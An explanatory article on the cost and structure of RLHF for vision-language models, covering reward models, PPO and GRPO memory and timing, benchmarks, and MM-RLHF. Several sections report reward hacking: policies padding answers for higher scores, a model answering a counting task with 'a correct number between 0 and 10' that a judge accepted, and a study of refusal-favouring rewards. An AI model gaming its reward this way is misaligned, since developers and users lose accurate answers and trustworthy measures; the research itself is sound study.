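# The cost and complexity of RLHF for vision-language models, and ways to shorten the pipeline

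## What the RLHF pipeline for vision-language models consists of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. Researchers developed it for text-only language models and later applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and reply in text. The method has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the VLM on example answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with human judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the VLM to produce answers that score highly.

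In VLMs, this training has mainly been used to reduce hallucination, which is when an answer includes a statement that the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF, which it describes as the first VLM to go through all three stages. The paper gives a typical example in which models were shown a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, replied that the rider was a woman, while LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not provide enough information to tell.

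### How a VLM takes in an image

A typical open VLM has three parts. The vision encoder, usually a network trained on captioned images, divides the image into small square patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the text.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, writes this conversion as a single matrix multiplication:

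$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the vision encoder, $Z_v$ is the set of features it outputs, and $W$ is the trainable projection matrix. The vectors in $H_v$, called visual tokens, have the same length as word vectors, so the language model can process them and the prompt as one sequence. It then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

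An image takes up many tokens in that sequence. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), uses an encoder that splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. Qwen-VL, another open model, compresses every image to 256 tokens (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). A ten-word question can therefore follow several hundred image tokens, and every model in the pipeline that takes the image has to process them.

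The strongest systems of 2025 and 2026 have moved away from this design. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) reports that the developers of GPT, Gemini and Claude now train one network on text and images together, with a smaller separate projector or none at all. Later training still uses supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Much of the published work on cheaper alignment also used open three-part models such as LLaVA.

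### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on images paired with prompts and example answers. It adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the example answer, given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. The tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describe two steps for LLaVA. The first step updates only the projection matrix, using a captioning task. The second updates both the projection matrix and the language model, using instructions and answers.

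Sun and colleagues used about 220,000 examples for this stage. GPT-4 wrote 98,000 of them, all conversations, from text descriptions of the images because it could not process the images themselves. The other 122,000 came from existing human-annotated datasets.

This stage produces the SFT model, which follows instructions about images but still hallucinates. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute the hallucinations to a lack of negative feedback. They argue that a model trained only to imitate answers, without seeing any marked as wrong, has trouble learning the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Sun and colleagues add that the people who write the example answers do not know what the model can perceive in an image. If an example names a detail that the model cannot perceive, imitation teaches it to guess.

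### Stage two: the reward model

The second stage needs preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 conversations held back from the first stage, had the SFT model regenerate the last reply in each, and asked crowdworkers to compare two such replies. They told the crowdworkers to pick the reply with fewer hallucinations, and to decide by helpfulness only if the two tied on hallucinations.

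The reward model starts from the weights of an SFT model, with one change at the output. Where the SFT model produces probabilities for the next token, the reward model has a linear layer that turns the vector of the last token into a single number, the score of the whole answer. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RM}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y_i) - r_\theta(I,x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

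Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two answers. The annotator preferred $y_i$, where $i$ is 0 or 1, and rejected $y_{1-i}$. The score $r_\theta$ comes from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RM}}$.

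Suppose an annotator looked at the motorcycle and preferred "nobody is riding it" to "the rider is a woman", and a half-trained reward model scores these answers 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −1, $\sigma(-1)$ about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. $\sigma$ of the gap can be read as the estimated probability that an annotator prefers the first answer, and training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same image and prompt.

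### Stage three: reinforcement learning

The last stage needs images and prompts but no example answers. A copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that developers want to align, and it writes the answers itself. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y\sim\pi_\phi(y\mid I,x)}\Big[r_\theta(I,x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\big)\Big]$$

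The policy $\pi_\phi$ has weights $\phi$ and gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\phi(y\mid I,x)$. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the set of images and prompts, $r_\theta$ is the frozen reward model from stage two, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. For example, if the policy makes an answer 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, the logarithm is 2, and with the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Sun and colleagues used, that answer loses 0.2 points of reward.

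The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In their survey *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) explain that for a VLM, the state is the image, the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. An answer that the current policy samples during training is called a rollout, and four models handle each rollout.

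1. The policy takes the image and the prompt and samples an answer, say "A woman is riding the motorcycle."
2. The reference model takes the same answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token. Comparing these with the policy's own probabilities yields the drift penalty.
3. The reward model takes the image, the prompt and the finished answer and returns one score, say −1.0.
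4. The value model, or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicted 0.4 before the first word. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the outcome was 1.4 lower, and this difference is the advantage of the first token.

PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It clips the update to limit how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy. The value model matters because the reward is a single number for an answer that may be a hundred tokens long. If the value model's prediction has already dropped to −1.0 once the policy has written "A woman", the opening gets the negative advantage and the words after it get an advantage of about zero.

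This stage updates two of the four models. The policy changes as described, and the value model adjusts its predictions towards the actual rewards. Sun and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model's weights. Developers keep the policy at the end.

All four are large networks. Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fit them on one GPU. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by $r$ and the other $r$ by 4,096. At $r = 64$, the value in their experiments, the thin matrices hold about 524,000 trainable parameters, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

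### Reward hacking, and online against offline training

The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, and the policy can exploit the differences to raise its reward score without improving what the score should measure. This is called reward hacking. With Sun and colleagues' plain reward model, the policy earned higher scores by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

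Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the preference pairs. A preferred answer differs from a rejected one in the quality people cared about, but also in random phrasing and in shallow features that happen to correlate with that quality, such as certain words. A reward model that has learned the shallow features will reward them. The drift penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind the annotators compared.

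PPO trains online, learning from fresh samples of the current policy. If the policy develops a new habit, the next batch of rollouts contains that habit and the reward model scores it. Offline training learns from a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to stored preference pairs without a separate reward model, is offline in its basic form. "Online" refers only to how the answers are sampled, however. In the LLaVA-RLHF experiments, annotators compared samples from the SFT model before reinforcement learning began, and no one collected new judgments as the policy changed.

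### How researchers measure the result

Six tests recur in papers on VLM alignment, and they do not all point the same way.

In Object HalBench, a model writes detailed descriptions of pictures whose objects annotators have already listed, and each description is checked against the list. Yu and colleagues report the share of responses that contain a hallucination and the share of object mentions that are hallucinations. The same group built MHumanEval, in which people mark the hallucinated passages in answers to 146 prompts. The score is the share of answers with at least one marked passage. Lower is better on all three measures.

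*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides annotations for 1,004 images so that a program can check responses without a language model as judge. For free descriptions, it reports three measures for which lower is better: CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image; Hal, the share of responses that mention any such object; and Cog, the share of mentions that refer to objects a model is likely to imagine. Higher is better for Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description includes; F1, which combines precision and recall on yes/no questions; and the overall AMBER Score, which averages F1 with (100 − CHAIR).

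*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark consisting entirely of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?". Half the questions are about objects that are in the image. The metrics are accuracy and F1, and higher is better for both.

MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench use GPT-4 as the judge. MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues created, has 96 open questions. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written one and grades it from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). The benchmark reports the average grade and the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers graded 0 to 2. LLaVA-Bench tests general helpfulness. GPT-4 rates the VLM's answers and a set of reference answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the VLM's rating as a percentage of the reference rating, so it can exceed 100.

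To run the full pipeline, a developer has to pay for human comparisons, train a reward model and a value model, keep a reference model in memory, and generate fresh rollouts throughout the last stage. To shorten it, the developer needs to know which of these parts can be removed and what the finished model loses without each.

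## Where the cost and the failures arise

LLaVA-RLHF is a good case study because Sun and colleagues published the data, the price, the training settings and a comparison of several versions of the pipeline. The reinforcement learning stage is the most demanding because it needs memory for four models and time to generate and process rollouts. Most of the failures come from the reward.

### From 10,000 comparisons to 256,000 rollouts

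Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on 10,000 human comparisons, or 30 cents each. The judgments could depend on small details. They gave the crowdworkers a worked example about a cat on a couch. According to the explanation, the first answer wrongly placed the cat's front paws under its chest when they were in front of it. But the label printed with the example marks that same answer as the one with fewer hallucinations. This may be only a typing error in the paper, but it illustrates how easily noise can enter such data.

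The reinforcement learning stage used 72,000 prompts: 50,000 LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. Sun and colleagues kept only the first question of each conversation, because GPT-4 had written the earlier replies in the later turns and some of those contained hallucinations. Training ran for about 500 PPO steps with 512 rollouts each, which makes about 256,000 rollouts. (The paper also describes the run as four passes over the prompts. That would give 288,000, so the count is approximate.)

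The reward model, trained on 10,000 human judgments, scored all of these rollouts. If people had compared the rollouts in pairs at the same price per comparison, the 128,000 comparisons would have cost $38,400, and every PPO step would have had to wait for their answers. Avoiding that expense and delay is the practical reason for training a reward model, but any error in the model affects the whole run.

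### Memory for four models

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup stores each weight in 16-bit form (2 bytes), along with a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes) that gives the direction to change it. The Adam optimizer, which updates the weights, keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight (4 bytes) and two 32-bit running averages computed from past gradients (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per trained weight, compared with 2 bytes per weight in a frozen model.

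Sun and colleagues paired a policy of 7 billion parameters (7B) with a 13B reward model. Because they initialized the value model from the reward model, it also had 13 billion parameters. Without LoRA, the memory would be:

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 7 billion | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model (trained) | 13 billion | 16 | 208 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 13 billion | 2 | 26 GB |
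| Reference model (frozen) | 7 billion | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | 40 billion | | 360 GB |

This estimate rounds the parameter counts, leaves out the vision encoders, counts a gigabyte as a billion bytes and assumes that the developer stores each model once. Some systems use more memory. *Rollplex* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same components for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open VLM, but with 32-bit gradients, which raise the total to 18 bytes per trained parameter. At that rate, LLaVA-RLHF would need 400 GB.

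Even 360 GB would fill four and a half GPUs of 80 GB each, and it does not include activations, the intermediate results that training must keep in order to compute gradients. These can be large. In the setup that Lu and colleagues describe, which spreads the trained model over eight GPUs, each GPU holds about 68 GiB of weights, gradients and optimizer data. The activations for one small batch add 28 GiB, and the cache used for generating answers adds another 29 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.)

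The value model accounts for more than half of the 360 GB, although developers discard it when training ends. Its size depends on the choice of reward model. If both are 7B models, the same calculation gives 252 GB.

LoRA cuts the total memory from 360 GB to about 90 GB. Sun and colleagues trained only the added matrices in the second and third stages, so all 40 billion original parameters stay frozen and take up 80 GB. At the rank they used, the added matrices have at most about 3% as many parameters as each trained model. For the policy and the value model together, that is about 0.6 billion parameters, which take up roughly 10 GB at 16 bytes each.

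Ninety gigabytes is still too much for one 80 GB GPU, but the four models use only two sets of frozen weights. The policy is the 7B SFT model with added matrices, and the reference model is the same SFT model without them. The reward and value models share the 13B SFT model, each with its own added matrices. Storing each set once brings the total to about 50 GB, which leaves some room for activations. However, LoRA does not reduce the number of models that have to process each rollout, and images make the rollouts long.

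### What images add

In the 13B version of LLaVA-RLHF, all four models take 336-pixel images, and each image becomes 576 visual tokens. Running each model once per rollout therefore means processing 4 × 576 = 2,304 visual tokens, or about 590 million over 256,000 rollouts. The policy and the value model process the same tokens again during PPO updates. The released 7B policy takes 224-pixel images, which become 256 tokens each, but it also learned from a 13B reward model.

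Newer VLMs often take in much more, especially with video. According to Lu and colleagues, a Qwen-VL encoder produces roughly 1,536 visual tokens for every 16 frames of 720p video. The median prompt in the four video datasets they used had between 470 and 5,900 tokens, compared with 60 and 90 in two text-only mathematics datasets. At the median, the prompt made up 79–98% of a video sample and 11–19% of a mathematics sample, where most of the text was the model's answer.

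Processing an existing token is much faster than generating a new one, though, because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. *TTRSD* (2026) gives timings for InternVL3-2B, a small open VLM, on a single A100 GPU. The prompt had 919 tokens and covered three image tiles (sections of a larger picture), and the answer had 111 tokens. Generating the answer took 13.2 seconds, or about 119 milliseconds per token. Scoring all 1,030 tokens of the prompt and answer in one pass took 94 milliseconds, less than the average time to generate a single token.

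In that measurement, generation took up 96.5% of the training step. But the test used a single sequence, which leaves most of the GPU idle. Real training runs generate many answers at once, which changes the share of the step spent on generation.

### How training time divides between rollouts and updates

Lu and colleagues timed complete training steps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight GPUs. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that replaces the value model with the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt. The table gives their results when the phases ran one after another. Most of the time outside generation went to scoring by the reference model and updating the policy.

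| Video dataset | Full step | Generating rollouts | Share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (short synthetic clips) | 44.5 s | 15.0 s | 34% |
| STAR (questions about actions) | 56.2 s | 23.9 s | 43% |
| PerceptionTest (real-world video) | 163.4 s | 79.7 s | 49% |
| LLaVA-Video-178K (longer videos) | 216.1 s | 133.7 s | 62% |

Generation took an even smaller share of the time in *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026). A GRPO step on eight H200 GPUs took about 250–280 seconds, and generation accounted for about 50 of them, roughly a fifth.

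These figures differ sharply from those for text-only models that write long chains of reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91% of reinforcement learning time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with an answer limit of 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. VLMs trained to reason at length can show the same pattern. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that rollouts took most of the reinforcement learning time for two such models.

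Whether rollouts are the bottleneck, as is commonly claimed, therefore depends on the task. They are when the model generates thousands of tokens in response to a short prompt. When the prompt is a video and the answer is short, processing the prompt again for scoring and updating can take longer than generating the answer. Dropping online sampling would save much less time in the second case. All the VLM timings above come from training without a value model. Classic PPO would add this second large network to every update, so generation would probably take an even smaller share of the time.

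The absolute times vary widely, so the number of steps alone is not enough to estimate total training time. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports about 10.5 hours for 20 GRPO steps on a 7B model with eight GPUs, or more than half an hour per step.

### Why plain RLHF gave longer answers

Using all four models did not guarantee a more accurate policy. Sun and colleagues compared four versions of their 7B model on two of the hallucination tests described earlier (POPE and MMHal-Bench), a helpfulness test (LLaVA-Bench), and MMBench, a set of 2,974 multiple-choice questions that tests general ability. Higher scores are better in every column.

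| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7.1 points but did not change the MMHal-Bench score. Most of the gain in helpfulness came from moving from a 7B to a 13B reward model, which would add 108 GB of memory without LoRA. The larger model did not reduce hallucination, and it lowered the MMBench score by another 1.9 points.

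Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward hacking through longer answers mentioned earlier. Longer answers are particularly harmful with images because each extra sentence about a picture is another chance to mention something that isn't there. The reward model also sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations, because it started from an SFT model that itself misread images.

Research on text-only models suggests that a bias toward longer answers is a general weakness of learned rewards. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B language models with PPO on three preference datasets, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, while 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets.

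Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On a dataset of conversations, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one, at 64% against 63%. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may favor longer answers, so this result casts doubt on the evaluation as well as on the reward. The same doubt applies to LLaVA-Bench, which GPT-4 grades.

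To address this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model more information. For photographs from COCO, a public dataset with human-written captions, they added five captions to the reward model's input. For some multiple-choice questions, they added three written explanations of the answer. If the policy invents a rider for the parked motorcycle and no caption mentions one, the reward model now has evidence against the claim. The policy never sees the captions, so it can still answer questions about images without captions after training. But the method needs training images with human-written descriptions, which adds to the human work required, even if someone else did that work earlier.

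Sun and colleagues also tried skipping reinforcement learning. They used the improved reward model to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data and trained on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench were between 81.2 and 81.8, hardly above the original model's 81.0, and scores on the other three benchmarks barely changed. They suggest that the filtered data may still have given the model no negative feedback on its own answers, or that the reward model may have been too weak to choose good data.

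### The constants that Sun and colleagues set by hand

To address the problem, Sun and colleagues used captions and also added several terms to the reward, choosing their sizes by hand. Each length term is a constant multiplied by the answer's length as a fraction of the 896-token maximum.

- **General questions:** −10 times the length fraction.
- **Requests for a detailed description:** −40 times the length fraction.
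- **Complex reasoning questions:** +2.5 times the length fraction, so longer answers earn more.
- **Questions with a known answer:** 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or irrelevant one.
- **Incomplete answers:** −8 points.

These numbers are large compared with the learned score. When a detailed description grows from 100 to 200 tokens, its length penalty rises from about 4.5 to 8.9 points, a difference of about 4.5. The policy gains from writing the longer description only if the reward model scores it higher by more than that difference. Under the formula used to train the reward model, a gap of that size corresponds to an estimated 99% probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. For a general question, the same increase in length adds about 1.1 points to the penalty, which corresponds to a probability of 75%.

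The constants may also have affected the benchmark results. LLaVA-Bench has separate scores for conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. From the SFT model to the final 7B model, conversation rose by 4.2 points, detailed description by 4.4 and complex reasoning by 14.5. Complex reasoning was the only category in which the reward increased with length. Its larger gain could come from better reasoning or from a judge biased toward longer answers.

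Sun and colleagues introduced the captions, the length terms and the correctness term together, so their table of results does not show how much each one helped. The improvement on MMHal-Bench from 1.8 to 2.1 could be due as much to the penalties as to the captions. The gain is also small, on a test of only 96 questions, and the share of answers with hallucinations did not fall.

The 7B model lost some general ability after RLHF, which researchers call an alignment tax. It scored 51.4 on MMBench, 0.7 points below the SFT model. At 13B the score rose from 57.5 to 60.1, and Sun and colleagues expect larger models to avoid the tax. But two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and POPE scores fell slightly at both. Half of the objects in POPE's questions are present in the pictures, but the 7B model answered "yes" to only 41.8% of the questions after RLHF, down from 47.1%. Its increased caution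 prevents some false claims but also leads it to deny objects that are present.

### Instability in later systems

PPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to images. Two 2026 papers on text-only models, *EasyPPO* and *Unlocking the Critic*, examine the value model, or critic. *EasyPPO* describes a problem with answers that reach the length limit before they finish, which developers sometimes exclude from training. If these answers are also excluded from the critic's training, the critic learns what reward to expect only when an answer is complete. Running over the limit is then not penalized, so more answers do so and the overall reward can fall. The proposed fix keeps unfinished answers in the critic's training but not in the policy's. Together with smaller critic batches, which limit the influence of extreme values, it kept training stable for 200–300 updates on coding, mathematics and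 search tasks.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that the instability comes from how developers optimize the critic rather than from having one. In its experiments, a well-trained critic could be frozen and used as the only reward for further training. But the critic's score had a length bias, which the policy exploited. When the score was used directly as the reward, performance first rose above that of ordinary PPO and then fell back. Correcting for length and reducing the score to two values, right or wrong, stopped the policy from exploiting the bias.

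VLM training can still collapse without a critic. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has no critic and also removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 7B model trained with DAPO collapsed late in the run. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) reports the same for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy dropped sharply while its choice of words became much more random. The missing drift penalty may contribute to these collapses, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the GLM developers also dropped it and list this among their improvements.

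A faulty reward on one task can harm a model's performance on others. The GLM developers trained one model on many kinds of visual question. They used a carefully tuned verifier, a program or model that checks answers, for science and mathematics, but the verifiers for some other image questions were poor. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and benchmark scores in those subjects fell sharply. In other pilot runs, the policy learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the judge model accepted it.

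Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much reward design matters. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2B to 32B, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which outputs were reward hacking.

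With the form-only reward, the judge classed 42.6% of the 2B model's outputs as hacking. The hacking rate fell to 18.3% at 32B, but the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32B model's outputs as worse than those of the SFT model. The reference answers cut the hacking rate to 25.5% at 2B and 11.9% at 32B.

This fits the LLaVA-RLHF result, in which the reward model improved once it had facts to check the answer against. But more information did not always help. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence, reward hacking in the 2B model rose slightly, to 27.7%. The policy could mention the right objects without using the image properly. On questions about charts, a VLM that judged the meaning of the evidence worked better than the keyword check.

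These experiments are limited as evidence about RLHF because their rewards were automated rather than based on human preferences, and the form-only reward was bad by design. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the policies and may share some of their errors. The comparison of algorithms did not include PPO. In a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase, GRPO had hacking rates of 48–53%, while RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, had rates of 67–68%. Hacking was common with both, so changing the algorithm did not make up for the bad reward.

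### Which costs have fallen

Developers can now avoid the largest item in the memory table, the value model, by using GRPO instead of PPO. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the saving at roughly half the memory, which is a general estimate rather than a measurement.

Pruning methods now greatly reduce the computation spent on visual tokens when a finished model answers questions, by discarding the tokens that contribute least. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, *EntropyPrune* (2026) kept 98.8% of the performance with 192 of the 576 tokens. *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports removing 94.4% of visual tokens while keeping more than 99% of performance, with 9.9 times less computation. Results vary with the model and the method. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *EntropyPrune* lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 66.9% when it kept a quarter of the tokens.

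Subtracting these savings from the cost of RLHF would be a mistake. According to *Fast-Slow Efficient Training for Multimodal Large Language Models via Visual Token Pruning* (2026), pruning during training creates a severe mismatch, because the model learns from shortened image sequences and later has to work with full ones. A developer who trains with pruned images needs a way to correct for this.

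Better scheduling saves time without changing what the model learns from. Lu and colleagues found that fewer than 19% of the GPU's processing units were active while the policy was writing its answers. Their system uses the spare capacity to process the image and prompt for the reference model and for the coming update, which can be done before the answer is finished. On a 32B model, training steps ran 1.23 to 1.30 times as fast as with the usual sequence on the same GPUs, and the rewards during training were almost identical.

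Other systems update the policy while the next rollouts are still in progress. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), this reduces the time GPUs spend waiting, but some answers then come from an older version of the policy, so training is no longer fully online. Even when answers come from the current policy, the software that generates them and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can distort the update.

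The cost of a reliable reward has not fallen in the same way. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* estimates that calling a proprietary model to judge every rollout would more than double the cost of training, while a local judge would occupy at least one GPU. The GLM developers wrote separate checking rules for each kind of task because "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but different answers when the task is to copy text from an image. They recommend testing each set of rules on the kinds of output the policy produces and revising any that fail.

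## The case for keeping a learned reward model

A set of preference pairs covers only the answers it contains, but a reward model trained on those pairs can score any new answer, as the one in LLaVA-RLHF did for every rollout. It can also handle questions with no single correct answer, such as a request to describe a photograph, and developers can reuse it for other policies. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models are particularly important for reinforcement learning where answers cannot be verified. On this view, developers should keep the reward model but build it more cheaply and make it harder to exploit.

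### MM-RLHF and its 120,000 comparisons

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) spent heavily on human data to see how much it could improve a VLM. They pooled 10 million questions about images and videos and sampled about 30,000. Strong models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, wrote the answers. More than 50 annotators worked for two months, with eight researchers checking quality. The annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, accuracy about the image and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. Any two answers with different ranks form a preference pair, so the 30,000 questions produced more than 120,000 pairs.

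If all the answers to a question were equally poor, the annotators wrote a correct one. If all were equally good, they added errors to create a rejected answer.

Human annotation took more than 8 minutes on average for each image question with long answers, according to the paper's main text, though an appendix says 6. The 9,575 questions of this kind alone therefore took roughly 960 to 1,280 hours. The researchers considered human annotation necessary because the answers often differed only in small details, and GPT-4o was much worse than people at comparing them.

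An ordinary reward model learns only which answer won, which wastes the written reasons. The MM-RLHF reward model, built on the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B, first writes a critique of the answer and then produces a score. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)\big]$$

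Here $x$ is the image or video together with the question, $y$ is an answer, and $c_t$ is the $t$-th token of its critique $c$. The first loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on critiques. The second is the usual reward model loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, except that the scoring layer also takes their critiques, $c_w$ and $c_l$, as input. During training these are reference critiques, because the model's own would be poor at first. The annotators' notes were too short to make good training targets, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add new judgments.

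Zhang and colleagues tested the critiques on 170 pairs from their own dataset. A reward model that only produced scores ranked every pair correctly for 50% of the questions. Training on the annotators' original notes raised this to 57%, and training on the expanded notes raised it to 67%. Supplying the human critiques at test time raised it to 87%, but those critiques can reveal the annotators' verdict, so this figure is better read as an upper limit.

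The drawback is that the reward model has to write each critique one token at a time. In online training, this would add a second round of text generation for every rollout.

### What the MM-RLHF reward model did for the policy

MM-RLHF avoids that cost because it keeps the reward model but trains the policy offline, with DPO. The reward model scores both answers in each preference pair, and the difference between the scores, $\delta = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$, determines how strongly DPO updates the policy on that pair:

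$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_{\text{ori}}\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

The researchers call this dynamic reward scaling. They set $\beta_{\text{ori}}$, the base strength, to 0.1 and recommend 0.5 for both $w$ and $k$. With these values, a score difference of 1 gives a strength of about 0.120, and a difference of 4 gives 0.143. The strength stays between 0.1 and 0.15, which prevents a few extreme scores from dominating training.

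They trained three small VLMs and tested them on 27 benchmarks. The table shows some results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. LLaVA-in-the-Wild is a version of LLaVA-Bench, and WildVision compares a model's answers with another model's.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (higher is better) | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| WildVision win rate (higher is better) | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| OCRBench, reading text in images (higher is better) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
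| MMHal-Bench grade (higher is better) | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Object HalBench, responses with hallucinations (lower is better) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| RealWorldQA, questions about real scenes (higher is better) | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Average rate of unsafe behavior (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |

Conversation and safety improved greatly. Most changes in general knowledge and chart reading were below one point, and scores on high-resolution images fell slightly. The MMHal-Bench grade rose by 0.86, but the share of answers with hallucinations did not change.

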